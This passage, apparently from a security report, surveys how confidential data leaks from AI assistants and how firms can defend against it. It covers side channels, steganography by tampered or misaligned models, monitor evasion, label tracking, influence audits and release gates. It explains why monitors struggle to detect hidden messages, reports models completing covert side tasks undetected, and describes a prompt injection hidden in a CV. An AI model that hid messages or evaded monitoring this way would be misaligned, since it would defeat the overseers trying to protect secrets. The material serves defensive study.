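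They report an average success rate of 95 percent, but they counted any recovery at least 50 percent similar to the original as a success. The medical questions were an easy target because they followed a standard form. The earlier conversations the system retrieved already scored 0.94 out of 1 for similarity in meaning to the victims' questions, and the full method hardly improved on that.

The legal replies are better evidence. On a measure that compares texts character by character, the retrieved examples scored 0.42. The full method raised this to between 0.86 and 0.94 for the three chatbots, which sent single tokens, but only to 0.49 for GPT-4o's API. The method did less well with the users' legal questions, where similarity in meaning rose from 0.47 to between 0.54 and 0.58. An observer could therefore recover much of a formulaic legal reply from some applications, but far less of the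 user's question.

Padding that reaches the user would help, though how much depends on the service. In a simulation, padding hid the token lengths, so the observer could use only what timing revealed about how the tokens were grouped. Timing alone identified the topic in 10 or 11 percent of cases for the GPT-based services, hardly better than guessing, and in 54 to 78 percent for the others, which produced several tokens in a single step.

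Zhang and colleagues also simulated fake packets by inserting copies of real ones. Adding up to 20 percent more packets reduced accuracy by an average of 2 percent. Doubling the number of packets cut accuracy to between 12 and 39 percent. McDonald and Bar Or found a much smaller effect with even more traffic, perhaps partly because their observer had the easier task of recognising one topic.

### Tests in 2026

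No published study appears to have retested the commercial services since OpenAI, Microsoft and the others changed them. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. Its full title refers to cloud services, but its tests used freely available models on the researchers' own server, so the results don't show whether the providers' fixes work.

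Researchers recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten models, using 60 prompts in six categories such as summaries, computer code and mathematics. From the replies alone, a classifier identified the category of an unfamiliar prompt 67.4 percent of the time, compared with 16.7 percent by chance. It most often confused code with mathematics, because both kinds of reply arrived at a similar pace. Their paper's abstract gives 76.7 percent, which doesn't match its detailed results.

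Their tests of agents are more relevant to the takeover firm. Small teams of agents worked on ten kinds of task, including contract analysis, medical reasoning and fixing software bugs. An observer who saw only the encrypted traffic between the agents and their model identified the kind of task about 86 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent by chance. An observer who watched just one agent was right 66.5 percent of the time when the agents all communicated directly with each other, and 78.0 percent when a central planner coordinated them.

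The observer was still 54.0 to 58.7 percent accurate without any information about packet sizes or data volume. The timing of an agent's calls to its model depends on the task, and padding doesn't change it. Pouryousef and colleagues conclude that a defence must reshape the traffic as a whole, but they didn't test padding, batching or constant-rate sending.

The agent tests favoured the observer. Every agent used the same small model, and the researchers captured the traffic inside their own machine, without the noise of a real network. The observer also needed training examples from a similar system. Accuracy fell from 83 to 52 percent when the agents in the training data were organised differently from those in the test.

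### Reply length and refusals through shared hardware

An observer may not need the network. Cloud companies often give customers separate graphics processors, or GPUs, in the same machine. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) showed that one customer can still learn about another's work because both GPUs use the machine's main memory.

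The observer's program repeatedly times reads of its own data from main memory. When a language model on the other GPU writes to main memory, the two compete for the same memory controller and the observer's reads slow down. In one test, reads that normally took 872 nanoseconds took about 6 nanoseconds longer. The slowdown lasts as long as the model is writing its reply, so its duration indicates the reply's length. The observer never sees the other customer's data or sends the model a request.

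Song and colleagues set the length of each reply and compared it with the observer's estimate. The rank correlation was 0.99, so the observer put the replies in almost the right order of length. When the length was not set in advance, the correlation was between 0.71 and 0.80. Both results apply only to runs in which the observer could tell where one reply ended and the next began. With three larger models, the observer could do this in six of nine runs, but not when requests came a second or less apart.

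The same measurement can show that a model has refused a request, if its refusals are shorter than its answers. With a small Qwen model, the observer reached 95.5 percent balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to refusals and answers. With a larger Qwen model, accuracy was 65 and 82 percent in two runs, and a third run gave no usable result. Results for a Llama model were unreliable. The method didn't work on a Mistral model, because that model answered the forbidden questions at full length. Even a correct inference doesn't reveal what the user asked.

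The leak also depends on how the model runs. It appeared when part of the model was kept in main memory because the GPU lacked space, so data moved steadily between the two. It did not appear in a standard production setup that combined the serving programs vLLM and LMCache, where data moved in short bursts and detection was no better than chance in four configurations. A firm that rents a whole machine avoids this observer.

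Song and colleagues tested two defences for shared machines. Placing the customers on separate memory controllers reduced the slowdown from 336 nanoseconds to 0.3. The other defence makes a program use a constant amount of main memory, whatever it is doing. In a test with artificial workloads, setting that amount to 256 mebibytes cut an observer's accuracy from 96 to 47 percent, no better than chance. They did not measure how much either defence would slow down a real service.

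## Hidden messages from a compromised or misaligned model

The size and timing of a reply can unintentionally reveal a secret. In the takeover example, only the staff newsletter contains a deliberate message, which a tampered model hides there for one reader.

### The prisoners' problem

In 1983 the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described this situation as a problem about two prisoners, Alice and Bob, who are in separate cells and want to plan an escape. As *Steganography and Broadcasting* (2015) recounts, their guard, Eve, lets them exchange messages only if the messages are understandable. Encryption would break that rule, so the prisoners have to hide their plan inside messages that look innocent.

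In the takeover firm, the altered model corresponds to Alice, the outside reader to Bob, and the filter or employee who checks the newsletter to the guard. The firm is worse off than a prison in one respect, because it asked for the newsletter and will deliver it to all staff.

### Cachin's criterion

Christian Cachin gave the guard's task a mathematical form in 1998. *Provably Secure Disambiguating Neural Linguistic Steganography* (2024) summarizes it as hypothesis testing: the guard sees a text and must decide whether it came from the innocent source or from the one that hides messages. Let P_C(x) be the probability of a text x when nothing is hidden, and P_S(x) its probability when something is. The relative entropy between the two is

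D(P_C ‖ P_S) = Σ P_C(x) · log₂( P_C(x) / P_S(x) ).

If D is zero, every text is equally likely with and without a hidden message. A monitor that sees only the text can then do no better than guess, whatever analysis it runs. The intended reader can still read the message because they know how to extract it.

When D is small, a single text gives the monitor little evidence. Cachin's result implies that a monitor that never flags an innocent text must miss at least a fraction 2^(−D) of the texts with hidden messages. Suppose a phrase appears in 50 percent of ordinary newsletters and 60 percent of those with a hidden message, and nothing else differs. D is then about 0.03 bits, and such a monitor would miss at least 98 percent of the newsletters with hidden messages.

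The evidence adds up over time. For 100 independent newsletters, D is about 2.9 bits and the minimum falls to 13 percent. A monitor could detect the phrase's overuse by counting it, but only if it has the normal rate for comparison.

For language models, nobody knows the normal rate with any confidence. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that building a reference set of model reasoning without hidden messages is circular, because someone would first have to know which samples contain none. Normal reasoning also varies between models and training methods, so one model's output is a poor reference for another's.

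### Why ordinary wording leaves room

A writer can express almost any thought in many acceptable ways, and a free choice among them can carry information unrelated to the thought. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) shows that, for a class of sources with limited memory, the number of bits a perfectly hidden message can carry approaches the entropy of the source, the same measure of uncertainty that applies to a secret.

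If the assistant were equally likely to write the newsletter in any of 1,024 ways, the newsletter's entropy would be 10 bits, so the choice of version could carry up to 10 bits of hidden information. Leaking the secret in the takeover memo takes only one bit. A form letter with a single permitted wording has zero entropy, so it can't carry a hidden message. Lampson wanted a strict format for bills for the same reason.

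### A model altered before deployment

First, an attacker can change a model before a firm installs it, so that the model hides the firm's secrets in the text it writes. The attacker can then read those secrets in any of that text the firm publishes, even if the firm runs the model on its own machines with little or no network access and believes its secrets can't get out.

*TrojanStego*, a 2025 paper by Meier and colleagues, showed that a model altered in this way can carry short secrets in fluent output. In *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (2026), Westphal, Navaie and Rosas studied how a defender might detect such a model.

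They argue that the defender learns little by comparing an altered model's output statistics with the original's. Any further training (fine-tuning) changes how likely a model is to choose each word, and firms often fine-tune models for ordinary reasons. The altered models in their tests differed measurably from the originals, but by amounts typical of heavy fine-tuning. In Cachin's terms, D is not zero, but the defender can't tell what caused the difference.

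They also calculate that hiding a large amount of data could shift the model's word probabilities by as little as 0.04 bits per token. That figure is probably too low, because the calculation assumes the model was already likely to choose every word needed to carry the message. The argument about fine-tuning doesn't depend on this figure.

Tests of general ability do not reliably reveal these alterations either. The altered models scored lower than the originals on standard benchmarks, with average losses ranging from about 3 to 33 percentage points. A firm might not notice a loss of 3 points, or might blame it on the fine-tuning it had asked for.

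Looking inside the model worked better. A language model processes text in layers, and a probe is a simple classifier used to predict a particular fact from the numbers in one layer. Westphal and colleagues put secrets into prompts and trained two kinds of probe on both the altered and the original models.

One kind of probe was meant to predict the bits of the hidden message, which a defender can do only after working out how the model hides it. At the last layer, these probes were right 95 to 100 percent of the time for most of the altered models and about 60 percent for the originals, where guessing would score 50 percent. The other kind was meant to recover the secret itself, and a defender can use it after merely suspecting that something is hidden. It also did better on the altered models than on the originals. In a harder test, where even the intended reader could not have recovered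 the secret from the text, it still did better on the altered models for all but one combination of model and training method.

A firm can use this method only if it has access to the model's internals and a clean copy of the model for comparison. That rules out most customers who rent a model over the internet. The test secrets were all four-letter strings, whereas a defender would have less idea what to look for in a memo. Westphal and colleagues add that an attacker might train a future model to evade the probes.

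### A model that hides information for its own ends

A model might also develop aims that its makers did not intend and hide information to pursue them. The hidden information could be meant for another copy of the model or for the same model later in a task. Research on this has focused on the reasoning text that many models write before they answer, because developers monitor it for signs of bad intent.

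The most direct test compares original reasoning with a paraphrase. Fabien Roger of Anthropic applied it to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025 and found no sign that the model relied on hidden content. In April 2026 Anthropic repeated it for Claude Mythos Preview:

1. The researchers collected 9,000 mathematics transcripts from an earlier version of the model.
2. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, paraphrased the reasoning, which should have erased most information hidden in word choice or punctuation.
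3. The researchers trained one copy of the underlying model on the original reasoning and another on the paraphrases.
4. They compared how well the two copies solved mathematics problems.

The two performed almost equally well, so whatever the paraphrases lost had contributed little to solving the problems. This is good evidence about mathematics but little evidence about confidential data, because a hidden message about a takeover would not help a model with algebra, and removing it would not lower the score.

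Anwar and colleagues see problems with the test even for its own purpose. Some hidden messages survive paraphrasing, so the two copies would perform equally well and the test would miss them. A copy might also fail to learn the code from a limited number of examples. A clumsy paraphrase could remove legitimate steps and create a difference where nothing was hidden. In 2026, they also noted that Anthropic was the only leading laboratory to have publicly reported tests of this kind. They reprint a passage of oddly worded reasoning by OpenAI's o3, published in 2025, and conclude that it could be either harmless or an attempt at a code.

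Other assessments test whether a model could conceal something if it tried. In a risk assessment of Mythos Preview, also from April 2026, Anthropic reported results from SHADE-Arena, where a model must complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. When Mythos Preview reasoned at length, it succeeded undetected about 3.8 percent of the time, up from roughly zero for earlier models. In another test, all recent Claude models failed to keep a password reliably secret over long conversations. That failure is mildly reassuring about deliberate concealment, but it also suggests that these models could leak a real password.

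Later reports are less reassuring. Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 describes the model's reasoning as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than earlier models'. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists as a limitation that these capabilities may be stronger than the company believes. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring found no "long-horizon strategic deception or oversight evasion". It also ranks the model among the most capable the company has tested at controlling its reasoning text and completing covert tasks, and calls this "weak evidence" that the model may be harder to monitor.

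*NEST* (February 2026) concluded that developers did not yet need to monitor agents for steganography but should keep testing for it. The September findings weaken the case against monitoring, because models seem to be getting better at concealment, although Anthropic has not observed a model using this ability for long-term deception.

### Detecting a hidden message by its effects

Anwar and colleagues propose judging a text by what it enables a reader to do. They compare the suspected receiver with a trusted model of similar ability that does not know the code, and give both the same question with and without the text. If I_rec and I_sen are the improvements in accuracy that the text brings to the receiver and to the trusted model, the normalized steganographic gap is

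1 − I_sen / I_rec.

A gap of 0 means the trusted model benefits as much as the receiver, and a gap of 1 means only the receiver benefits. In one experiment, models trained to reason about coin flips in private codewords produced text that raised the receiver's accuracy by 52 percentage points. A trusted model that knew some of the codewords gained 37 points, for a gap of 0.29, while one that knew none gained very little, for a gap of 0.92.

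The measure can work even when D is zero, because it doesn't depend on the text looking unusual. But the auditor must be able to run the receiver and choose the right question. This is feasible when a model may be writing to itself. It is much harder with an altered model, because the receiver is an attacker whose decoding software the firm doesn't have.

The gap also measures concealment rather than leakage. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarize loan applications in a tone that depended on the applicant's nationality. Any capable reader could notice the tone, so there was no positive gap. The assistant's remark about joining forces with a rival would also produce no gap, because the manager can understand it without a code.

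### Why the label still holds

A confidentiality label covers a hidden message as well as a paraphrase, because it does not depend on detecting either. If the assistant wrote the newsletter while the memo was in the conversation, the confidentiality rule in FIDES would stop it from emailing the newsletter to all staff.

The leak happens when someone removes the label because the newsletter looks harmless. A reviewer might catch a careless paraphrase, but Cachin's criterion implies that close reading may not help them detect a well-hidden message.

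Labels only work against a malicious model if they also follow everything the model stores. If the assistant reads the memo on Monday and saves an unlabeled note, Friday's newsletter can carry the answer even though the memo is no longer in the conversation. Labels on text also don't cover implicit flows, which a malicious model could use deliberately, for instance by choosing which web page to visit as a signal.

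### Limiting readers and formats

The most dependable defence is to send labeled text only to people who are already allowed to read the secret. If the general counsel receives a memo with a hidden message about the deal, she learns nothing she wasn't allowed to know. The firm still has to make sure she doesn't forward the memo, since the next reader might have the key to decode the message.

For wider audiences, the assistant can write in a separate conversation without the memo, as it could for the manager's summary, so that even a compromised model has no answer to hide in the text.

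When an answer has to draw on the secret, making the model choose from a fixed list of options limits how many bits it can pass on, even if it is malicious. This doesn't protect a one-bit secret like the takeover memo.

### Rewriting by a trusted model

A firm can also have a second, trusted model rewrite each text before anyone receives it. The rewriter keeps the meaning but changes the wording, which destroys many messages hidden in the choice of words. Dimgba and Williams (2026) tested this in *STEGOGUARD-LM* with two kinds of hidden message, one of only one to four bits and one much longer. They counted a message as stopped unless the intended reader could recover all of it.

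| When the system rewrites | Short messages stopped | Long messages stopped | Clean replies rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 103 of 104 | 104 of 104 | 104 of 104 |
| When a sensitive detector flags the text | 72 of 104 | 104 of 104 | 35 of 104 |
| When a cautious detector flags the text | 1 of 104 | 51 of 104 | 1 of 104 |

The rewriting was the same in all three rows, so the differences come entirely from the detector. Short messages were the hardest to detect, presumably because they change the text least, and they matter most for a secret like the memo. A firm that wants this protection should therefore rewrite everything.

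An attacker may also adapt. In a smaller test with 48 replies and the sensitive detector, an attacker who could switch to the other kind of message after a failure delivered 19 or 20 bits in the final round, while one who never switched delivered 10. The gain came from six or seven replies and may be due to chance. Making the rewriter's wording partly random gave no clear advantage.

These results cover only the methods that Dimgba and Williams built, and the attacker could choose only from a prepared list. Dimgba and Williams caution that a message may still reveal something even if the reader can't fully recover it. Only other models judged whether the rewritten replies remained useful, so it is uncertain whether human readers would find them less useful.

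A rewriter preserves meaning, so it also preserves any message the model hides in the meaning. If a newsletter mentions one topic and leaves out another, a faithful rewrite will do the same, and an attacker could have agreed in advance on what that choice signifies. A rewritten text therefore still needs its original label. Rewriting is more useful as an extra precaution for text the firm has already decided to release, for instance after one of a release gate's checks.

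Anwar and colleagues trained a different kind of rewriter to make coded reasoning understandable to the trusted model instead of erasing the code. On the coin-flip task, it nearly eliminated the gap while leaving the reasoning useful to the model that wrote it. For a firm that suspects its model, this could be more useful than erasing the message, because it would show what the model had been hiding.

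### Checking where the weights came from

A firm can also check that the model it installed is the one the developer released, not an altered copy. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are stored as files. If the developer publishes a cryptographic hash of these files (a short fingerprint that changes if any part of them changes), the firm can compute the hash of its own copy and compare the two. A digital signature can show that the published hash came from the developer.

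A matching hash rules out tampering between the developer and the firm, but it can't show that the developer's version was clean. Many firms install versions that a third party has fine-tuned. For these versions, a match confirms only that the firm has the file the third party published, so the firm needs to trust that party or do the fine-tuning itself. A firm that rents a model can't compute the hash and depends on the provider's controls.

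The check takes little effort, and a verified original also gives the firm the clean copy that Westphal and colleagues' probes require. But the check does not protect against a model that developed its own aims in training, because those aims would be part of the genuine weights.

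## Working out which input influenced an output

Keeping the memo's label on everything the assistant writes after opening the memo protects the firm against both paraphrases and hidden messages. But the label also ends up on text that has nothing to do with the deal. To narrow the label's use safely, the firm needs evidence of which inputs the model used.

### How everything becomes secret

Suppose the assistant opens the takeover memo on Monday and then drafts the canteen menu in the same conversation. Under the basic tracking scheme of Costa and colleagues, the menu gets the memo's "secret" label. The assistant saves the menu in a file of staff notices, which makes the file secret too. On Tuesday it reads the file to answer a question about parking, and the answer also becomes secret. Neither the menu nor the answer reveals the deal, but the firm can no longer send either to its staff.

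*Flowsh*, the command shell for agents, spreads labels in a similar way. It keeps one label per file, so a single secret line marks the whole file as secret, and any later command that reads the file picks up the label.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this "label explosion" and describes tracking labels through language models as an open problem. Among other research directions, it proposes removing or altering an input and measuring how the agent's actions change.

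### Writing the answer again from fewer inputs

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, look for a smaller set of inputs that would have been enough to produce the answer. The method has four steps:

1. The model answers as usual, with every document available. Call this answer y.
2. The software tries less restrictive labels. For each one, it keeps only the documents at or below that label and measures how likely the model would be to write y from those documents alone.
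3. If y is still almost as likely, the label is a candidate. The application chooses among the candidates.
4. The model writes a new answer from the remaining documents. The application returns this new answer with the narrower label.

The measure in the second step is perplexity, which is lower when the model finds a text more predictable. If C is the full set of documents and C_L contains only those at or below label L, then L is a candidate when

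perplexity(y | C_L) − perplexity(y | C) ≤ λ,

where λ is the loss the operator will accept.

Suppose the conversation contains both the memo and a public list of canteen dishes, and someone asks for Monday's menu. Removing the memo hardly changes how likely the answer is, so the answer can be labelled public. If the finance director asks what the memo recommends, removing the memo makes the original answer much less likely, so that answer keeps its secret label.

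Sometimes more than one set of documents is enough to produce an output. In an example from the paper, answering a question requires two people's social security numbers and dates of birth. Document A has both facts about the first person. Document B has the second person's number, C has that person's date of birth, and D has both. The model can answer from A, B and C, or from A and D. If each document has its own label, neither combination is less restrictive than the other, so the application has to choose between them.

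The fourth step keeps the secret out of the text even if the search result is wrong. If the search misses the memo's influence, the new answer may be incomplete, but the model can't have copied or paraphrased a memo it didn't see. This holds even if planted instructions caused the error. The assistant's earlier replies also count as documents, so they need correct labels too.

### How often the search finds a narrower label

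Siddiqui and colleagues tested the search on questions like the one about social security numbers. Each question came with 14 documents, which gave 16,384 possible combinations. The search found exactly the right set, or sets, for 86 percent of the 64 questions. They also asked the model which documents it had used. The smaller version of Llama 2 was right 1.6 percent of the time and the larger one 12.7 percent, so a model's account of its own sources was unreliable in this test.

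The results were weaker on news articles, which had only two labels, reliable and unreliable. A less restrictive label was possible for 647 of 3,465 questions. The search found it in 57 percent of those cases with the smaller model and 39 percent with the larger one. In 23 percent of the cases where the smaller model narrowed a label, it dropped one that the correct answer needed.

The paper's abstract reports that the method gave an agent a better label in more than 85 percent of cases. This figure comes from 20 conversations in which the label could be improved. The smaller model improved it in 17 of them and the larger model in 19. The labels in these conversations marked reliability, so the results are only indirect evidence about secrets. The method treats reliability and confidentiality labels the same way, but a confidential document may influence an answer differently from an unreliable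 web page.

Accuracy fell sharply when λ was too high or too low. The best value differed between the social security test and the news test, so a firm would have to find a suitable value for its own documents.

With two labels, the method needs only one comparison and one new answer. The amount of computation can grow quickly when labels combine in many ways, as lists of permitted readers do.

### Faster estimates of what matters

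*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids the search by choosing the relevant parts of the conversation before the agent's next step. In one version, a second language model lists the parts the agent needs. The other version uses attention scores, which estimate how strongly each part of the input affects the output. The software combines the labels of the chosen parts, hides everything with a stricter label than the combined one, and lets the agent continue. If the next tool call would break the rules, the software asks the user for permission.

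They tested this on 37 shopping, payment and flight-booking tasks involving private data. Asking the user to confirm every tool call led to unnecessary requests in 11 tasks. The version with a second language model reduced this to 3, and the version with attention scores to 6. Each version also hid private data that the agent needed, instead of asking to use it, in 4 tasks. These counts follow the paper's discussion of its results, because its definitions of the two error rates appear to be reversed. In a separate banking test, the extra checks roughly doubled the time per task, from 4.4 seconds to between 8.7 and 9.7.

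*GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) measures in bits how much a passage influences a language model's output. The model converts words into lists of numbers before processing them, and GIF calculates how much the output would shift if the numbers for one passage changed slightly. In the paper's example, a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV and an AI agent follows it. The hidden instruction scores 82 bits, compared with 27 for the employer's hiring criteria.

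The proof assistant Lean has checked the proof that the score doesn't understate the flow, but the proof covers only small changes around the current input, so it doesn't cover changing the takeover memo from "yes" to "no". The scores also measure how visible these small numerical changes are, not how much of a secret an observer learns, so a firm can't compare them with the one bit in the memo.

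### When the choice of label reveals the secret

Siddiqui and colleagues' guarantee covers the text of the new answer but not the choice of its label. The software chooses the label by comparing answers, and the memo influenced one of them.

Suppose a manager outside the deal asks the assistant what staff should expect next year, and the firm allows only public answers to reach the manager. If the memo shows that there is no deal, the original answer describes a steady year. The public documents support this answer, so the assistant rewrites it from them and sends it. If the memo shows that there is a deal, the original answer mentions expansion. The public documents don't make that answer likely, so it stays marked as secret and the software blocks it. A manager who knows how the system works can tell from the missing answer that there is a deal.

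Each choice between two labels can reveal up to one bit. *RTBAS* has the same weakness, because its screening model reads the whole conversation, including the secrets, to decide what is relevant.

*SPA* (2026), which describes a system that checks an agent's plan before running it, has a rule that would prevent this leak. Each step takes the join of the labels on the data it uses and a further label, pc, which records whether secret data decided that the step would run:

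label of the step = pc ⊔ labels of the data used.

If software read the memo to decide that an answer could be public, pc would be H. The answer would then have the label H ⊔ L = H, even though its text came only from public documents. Applying the rule strictly cancels the benefit of the search, unless someone authorised to declassify information accepts that the choice of label may reveal something.

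Choosing the label before looking at the secret is safer. Siddiqui and colleagues note that if the application knows who will receive an answer, it can skip the search and give the model only documents that person may read. They also compare their method to secure multi-execution, an older technique that runs a program once for each security level and gives each run only the data allowed at that level. If the assistant always answers the manager from the public run, the memo can't affect what the manager receives. But this doesn't help the finance director book the lawyers, because nothing in the public run's data shows that a booking is needed.

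### Tracing a source through an agent's records

A firm can't identify which document led to an assistant's past action by choosing a label in advance. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which is designed to determine from an agent's log whether material that an attacker could have written influenced a sensitive action, such as sending an email or running code.

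The software records the agent's tool calls, including what the agent writes to memory and later retrieves. It builds a graph linking each piece of data to its source, and saves the source labels with the agent's stored notes. If the agent saves a document on Monday and uses it on Thursday, the link remains even though the conversation has ended.

When the agent takes a sensitive action, NeuroTaint finds every recorded source that could have reached it and runs the following checks:

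1. It searches the action's arguments for a unique marker that it attached to the source.
2. It looks for shared sequences of text, in case the agent copied only part of the source.
3. It compares meanings, first against the whole source and then against smaller pieces, since one relevant paragraph can get lost in a long page.
4. If none of these finds a match, it tests whether the source could have caused the action without its content appearing there.

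The last check is a counterfactual test. The software replaces the source with a neutral statement, such as "No relevant information found", and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the same call. If the answer is no, the software reports an implicit flow.

In the takeover example, the calendar request contains only a date and a time, so the first three checks should find nothing. But if the model predicts that the assistant would not have booked the lawyers without the memo, NeuroTaint would identify the memo as the cause. NeuroTaint doesn't rerun the assistant to test this prediction. The model also produces its own confidence score, which Cai and colleagues don't treat as a calibrated probability.

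### Results on TaintBench

Cai and colleagues built a benchmark called TaintBench with 400 scenarios, 20 for each of 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, an untrusted source was meant to influence a sensitive action. They ran each scenario five times and counted it as detected if the software flagged at least three runs.

NeuroTaint had an F1 score of 0.928, compared with 0.522 for a baseline modeled on FIDES. It missed 13 of the 200 real flows and raised 16 false alarms. The table shows results for some of the groups included in these totals.

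| Type of scenario | Total | Flagged by NeuroTaint | Flagged by baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source influences the action without appearing in it | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Source reappears in a later session or another agent | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Agent rewords the source over several steps | 42 | 35 | 31 |
| No influence, but source and action share a topic | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| No influence, and the model could know the content already | 6 | 1 | 3 |
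| Other scenarios with a source and an action but no influence | 140 | 1 | 94 |

The result for implicit flows is the most relevant to the calendar booking. The cross-session result shows that saving labels with stored notes is useful.

NeuroTaint wrongly flagged all 14 scenarios in which the source and the action merely shared a topic. A company's documents often share topics. If the takeover assistant read the memo and then summarized newspaper reports about Halden, NeuroTaint might wrongly name the memo as the source of the summary. Fourteen scenarios are too few to estimate how often this would happen.

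The low rate of false alarms elsewhere may also be too favourable. Cai and colleagues write that "safe-control policies" used a similarity threshold of 0.95, while ordinary comparisons used 0.60. If this means that harmless scenarios needed a higher similarity score to be flagged, a firm would see more false alarms than the results suggest, because it can't tell in advance which cases are harmless.

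The baseline's 17 out of 40 does not measure how FIDES would perform. The baseline treated a known path from a source to an action as strong evidence of influence, and it flagged nothing on four of the 20 frameworks. Leaving those four out would raise its F1 only to about 0.58, while a detector that flagged every scenario would score 0.67. The FIDES system that Costa and colleagues describe should do better on implicit flows within one conversation, because once an untrusted page enters the conversation, FIDES marks the model's next tool call as untrusted, whether or not the page influenced it.

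The two detectors scored almost the same on two existing benchmarks of unsafe agent behaviour. NeuroTaint had a large advantage only on the benchmark its own developers built. Two of the developers independently reviewed the labels for all 400 scenarios before computing the results, which reduces the risk of bias, but the developers also chose which kinds of flow to include.

The main test used GPT-4.1 mini as the agent. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, NeuroTaint found only 55 percent of the intended flows. A stronger model may ignore the planted instructions, and the benchmark still counts the scenario as a real flow even when none occurred. The result therefore doesn't necessarily mean that NeuroTaint was worse at detection.

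NeuroTaint defines a source as a tool that may return attacker-controlled content, so TaintBench provides little evidence of how well NeuroTaint would trace secrets from a trusted memo. The same steps could start from confidential documents, but the error rates might differ. The audit begins only when the agent takes an action, so it would never examine a booking that the assistant decided not to make.

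The audit runs after the event and takes about a quarter of a second per run. It could show the firm that the memo led to the booking, but by then the calendar company would already have the request. The firm could still use the finding to set stricter rules for that tool.

### When two sources would each have been enough

A counterfactual test can miss a source that influenced an action. Suppose the assistant has read both the takeover memo and a confidential email in which the chief executive confirms the deal, and either one alone would have led it to book the lawyers. Removing just one of them would not change the booking, so the test would wrongly rule out that document's influence.

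| What the assistant can read | Does it book the lawyers? |
|---|---|
| Memo and email | Yes |
| Email only | Yes |
| Memo only | Yes |
| Neither | No |

NeuroTaint replaces one source at a time, so it can miss the influence of two sources that contain the same secret. If a memo and an email can each lead to a booking that reveals the secret, replacing only one of them leaves the booking unchanged. The test would then conclude that neither document mattered, even if its predictions were perfect. It works better when an action needs both sources, because replacing either one changes the result.

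The assistant's own notes can cause the same problem. If it has already written "the deal is going ahead" in the conversation, replacing only the memo leaves that note in place. The model may then predict that the booking would still happen, which would wrongly suggest that the memo didn't influence it.

Testing the effect of removing every combination of sources would catch these cases, but each additional source roughly doubles the number of tests. Ten sources would require 1,023 tests.

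Siddiqui and colleagues' method avoids much of this difficulty by removing every document above a given label at once. If the memo, the email and the assistant's note are all secret, the method removes all three, the original decision to book becomes unlikely, and the secret label stays. If the email were public, the assistant could justify the booking from the email alone, and a public label would be correct.

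An auditor could do the same by replacing all the secret sources together. This takes one test per label instead of one per combination. It would show whether confidential information led to the booking, but not which document it came from.

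## Checks before release and what they cost

Several systems check what an agent is about to do and can stop the data before it leaves, rather than tracing a leak afterwards. These checks can leave tasks unfinished, trigger requests for approval and require extra computation.

### Keeping the memo from the planning model

In FIDES, the model that plans the steps doesn't have to read the data it handles. Suppose the finance director asks the assistant to email a summary of the takeover memo to the general counsel:

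1. A tool fetches the memo, which has the label H. The conversation so far has the label L. Because the memo's label is stricter, the software stores the memo in a variable and adds only the variable's name to the conversation.
2. The planning model asks a separate model, which has no tools, to summarize the variable. The software stores the summary in a new variable, also labeled H.
3. The planning model requests an email to the general counsel and gives the name of the new variable as the body.
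4. The software replaces the name with the summary, checks that the general counsel may read it, and sends the email.

The planning model can't paraphrase, hide or act on an answer it hasn't received. The conversation also stays public, so the assistant can still post the canteen menu afterwards. The isolated model could restate the secret or hide a message in its summary, but the summary keeps the memo's label. An eavesdropper can still see the email's length and when it is sent.

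The protection weakens when the next step depends on the memo's contents. The planning model must then either open the variable that holds the memo, which adds the memo's label to the conversation, or run a yes-or-no query whose answer reveals the whole secret.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, which has 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals. The tests were about prompt injection, so FIDES hid data because it came from untrusted sources, not because it was confidential. The table shows results with GPT-4o, with task completion averaged over the benchmark's four environments. It leaves out attacks that AgentDojo wrongly counted as successful.

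| Agent | Label checks | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Off | 152 | 84% |
| Basic | On | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES | Off | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES | On | 0 | 50% |

The checks stopped every attack on both agents, and hiding data let the agents complete some of the tasks they had failed because of the checks. Hiding data without the checks was about as effective as asking a model to discard unneeded tools at the start, a defence that let 20 attacks through.

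The benefit depended on the model and the task. GPT-4o sometimes confused variable names, and FIDES completed 41 percent of travel tasks with checks, while the basic agent completed 73 percent. With o1, a model that reasons before it answers, FIDES completed 16 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent under the same checks.

Hiding data from an agent can also make it guess. In one banking task, the agent had to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The transaction descriptions were hidden in variables, so the agent judged by the amounts, decided a large payment was suspicious and changed the password. This broke no rule, because the agent had used only trusted data.

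### A gate on outgoing calls

FIDES compares labels and doesn't examine what a text says. FlowSeal, the release gate that Shim and colleagues presented in September 2026, adds a judgment about the text itself. It is designed for an outsider who talks an agent into disclosing someone's private records:

1. Before the agent starts, the owner or the software registers each sensitive record, along with its owner and the people allowed to receive it.
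2. Ordinary code sits between the agent and its tools. When the agent reads something, the code notes which registered records appear in it.
3. When the agent tries to write or share something, the code looks up the recipient. It lets the call through if the owner trusts the recipient and blocks it if the owner has barred them.
4. For any other recipient, the code sends the relevant records and the proposed text to an isolated model, which answers SAFE or BLOCKED.
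5. If the answer is BLOCKED, the agent can rewrite the text or ask the owner for consent.

The agent can't skip the check, and the isolated model never receives the conversation in which the outsider argues for disclosure. Shim and colleagues prove that nothing derived from a registered record reaches an unauthorised recipient unless the isolated model wrongly outputs SAFE. The guarantee depends on how often it makes that mistake.

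In simulations, it made few. The researchers compared FlowSeal with the two-stage privacy instructions that had performed badly against omission.

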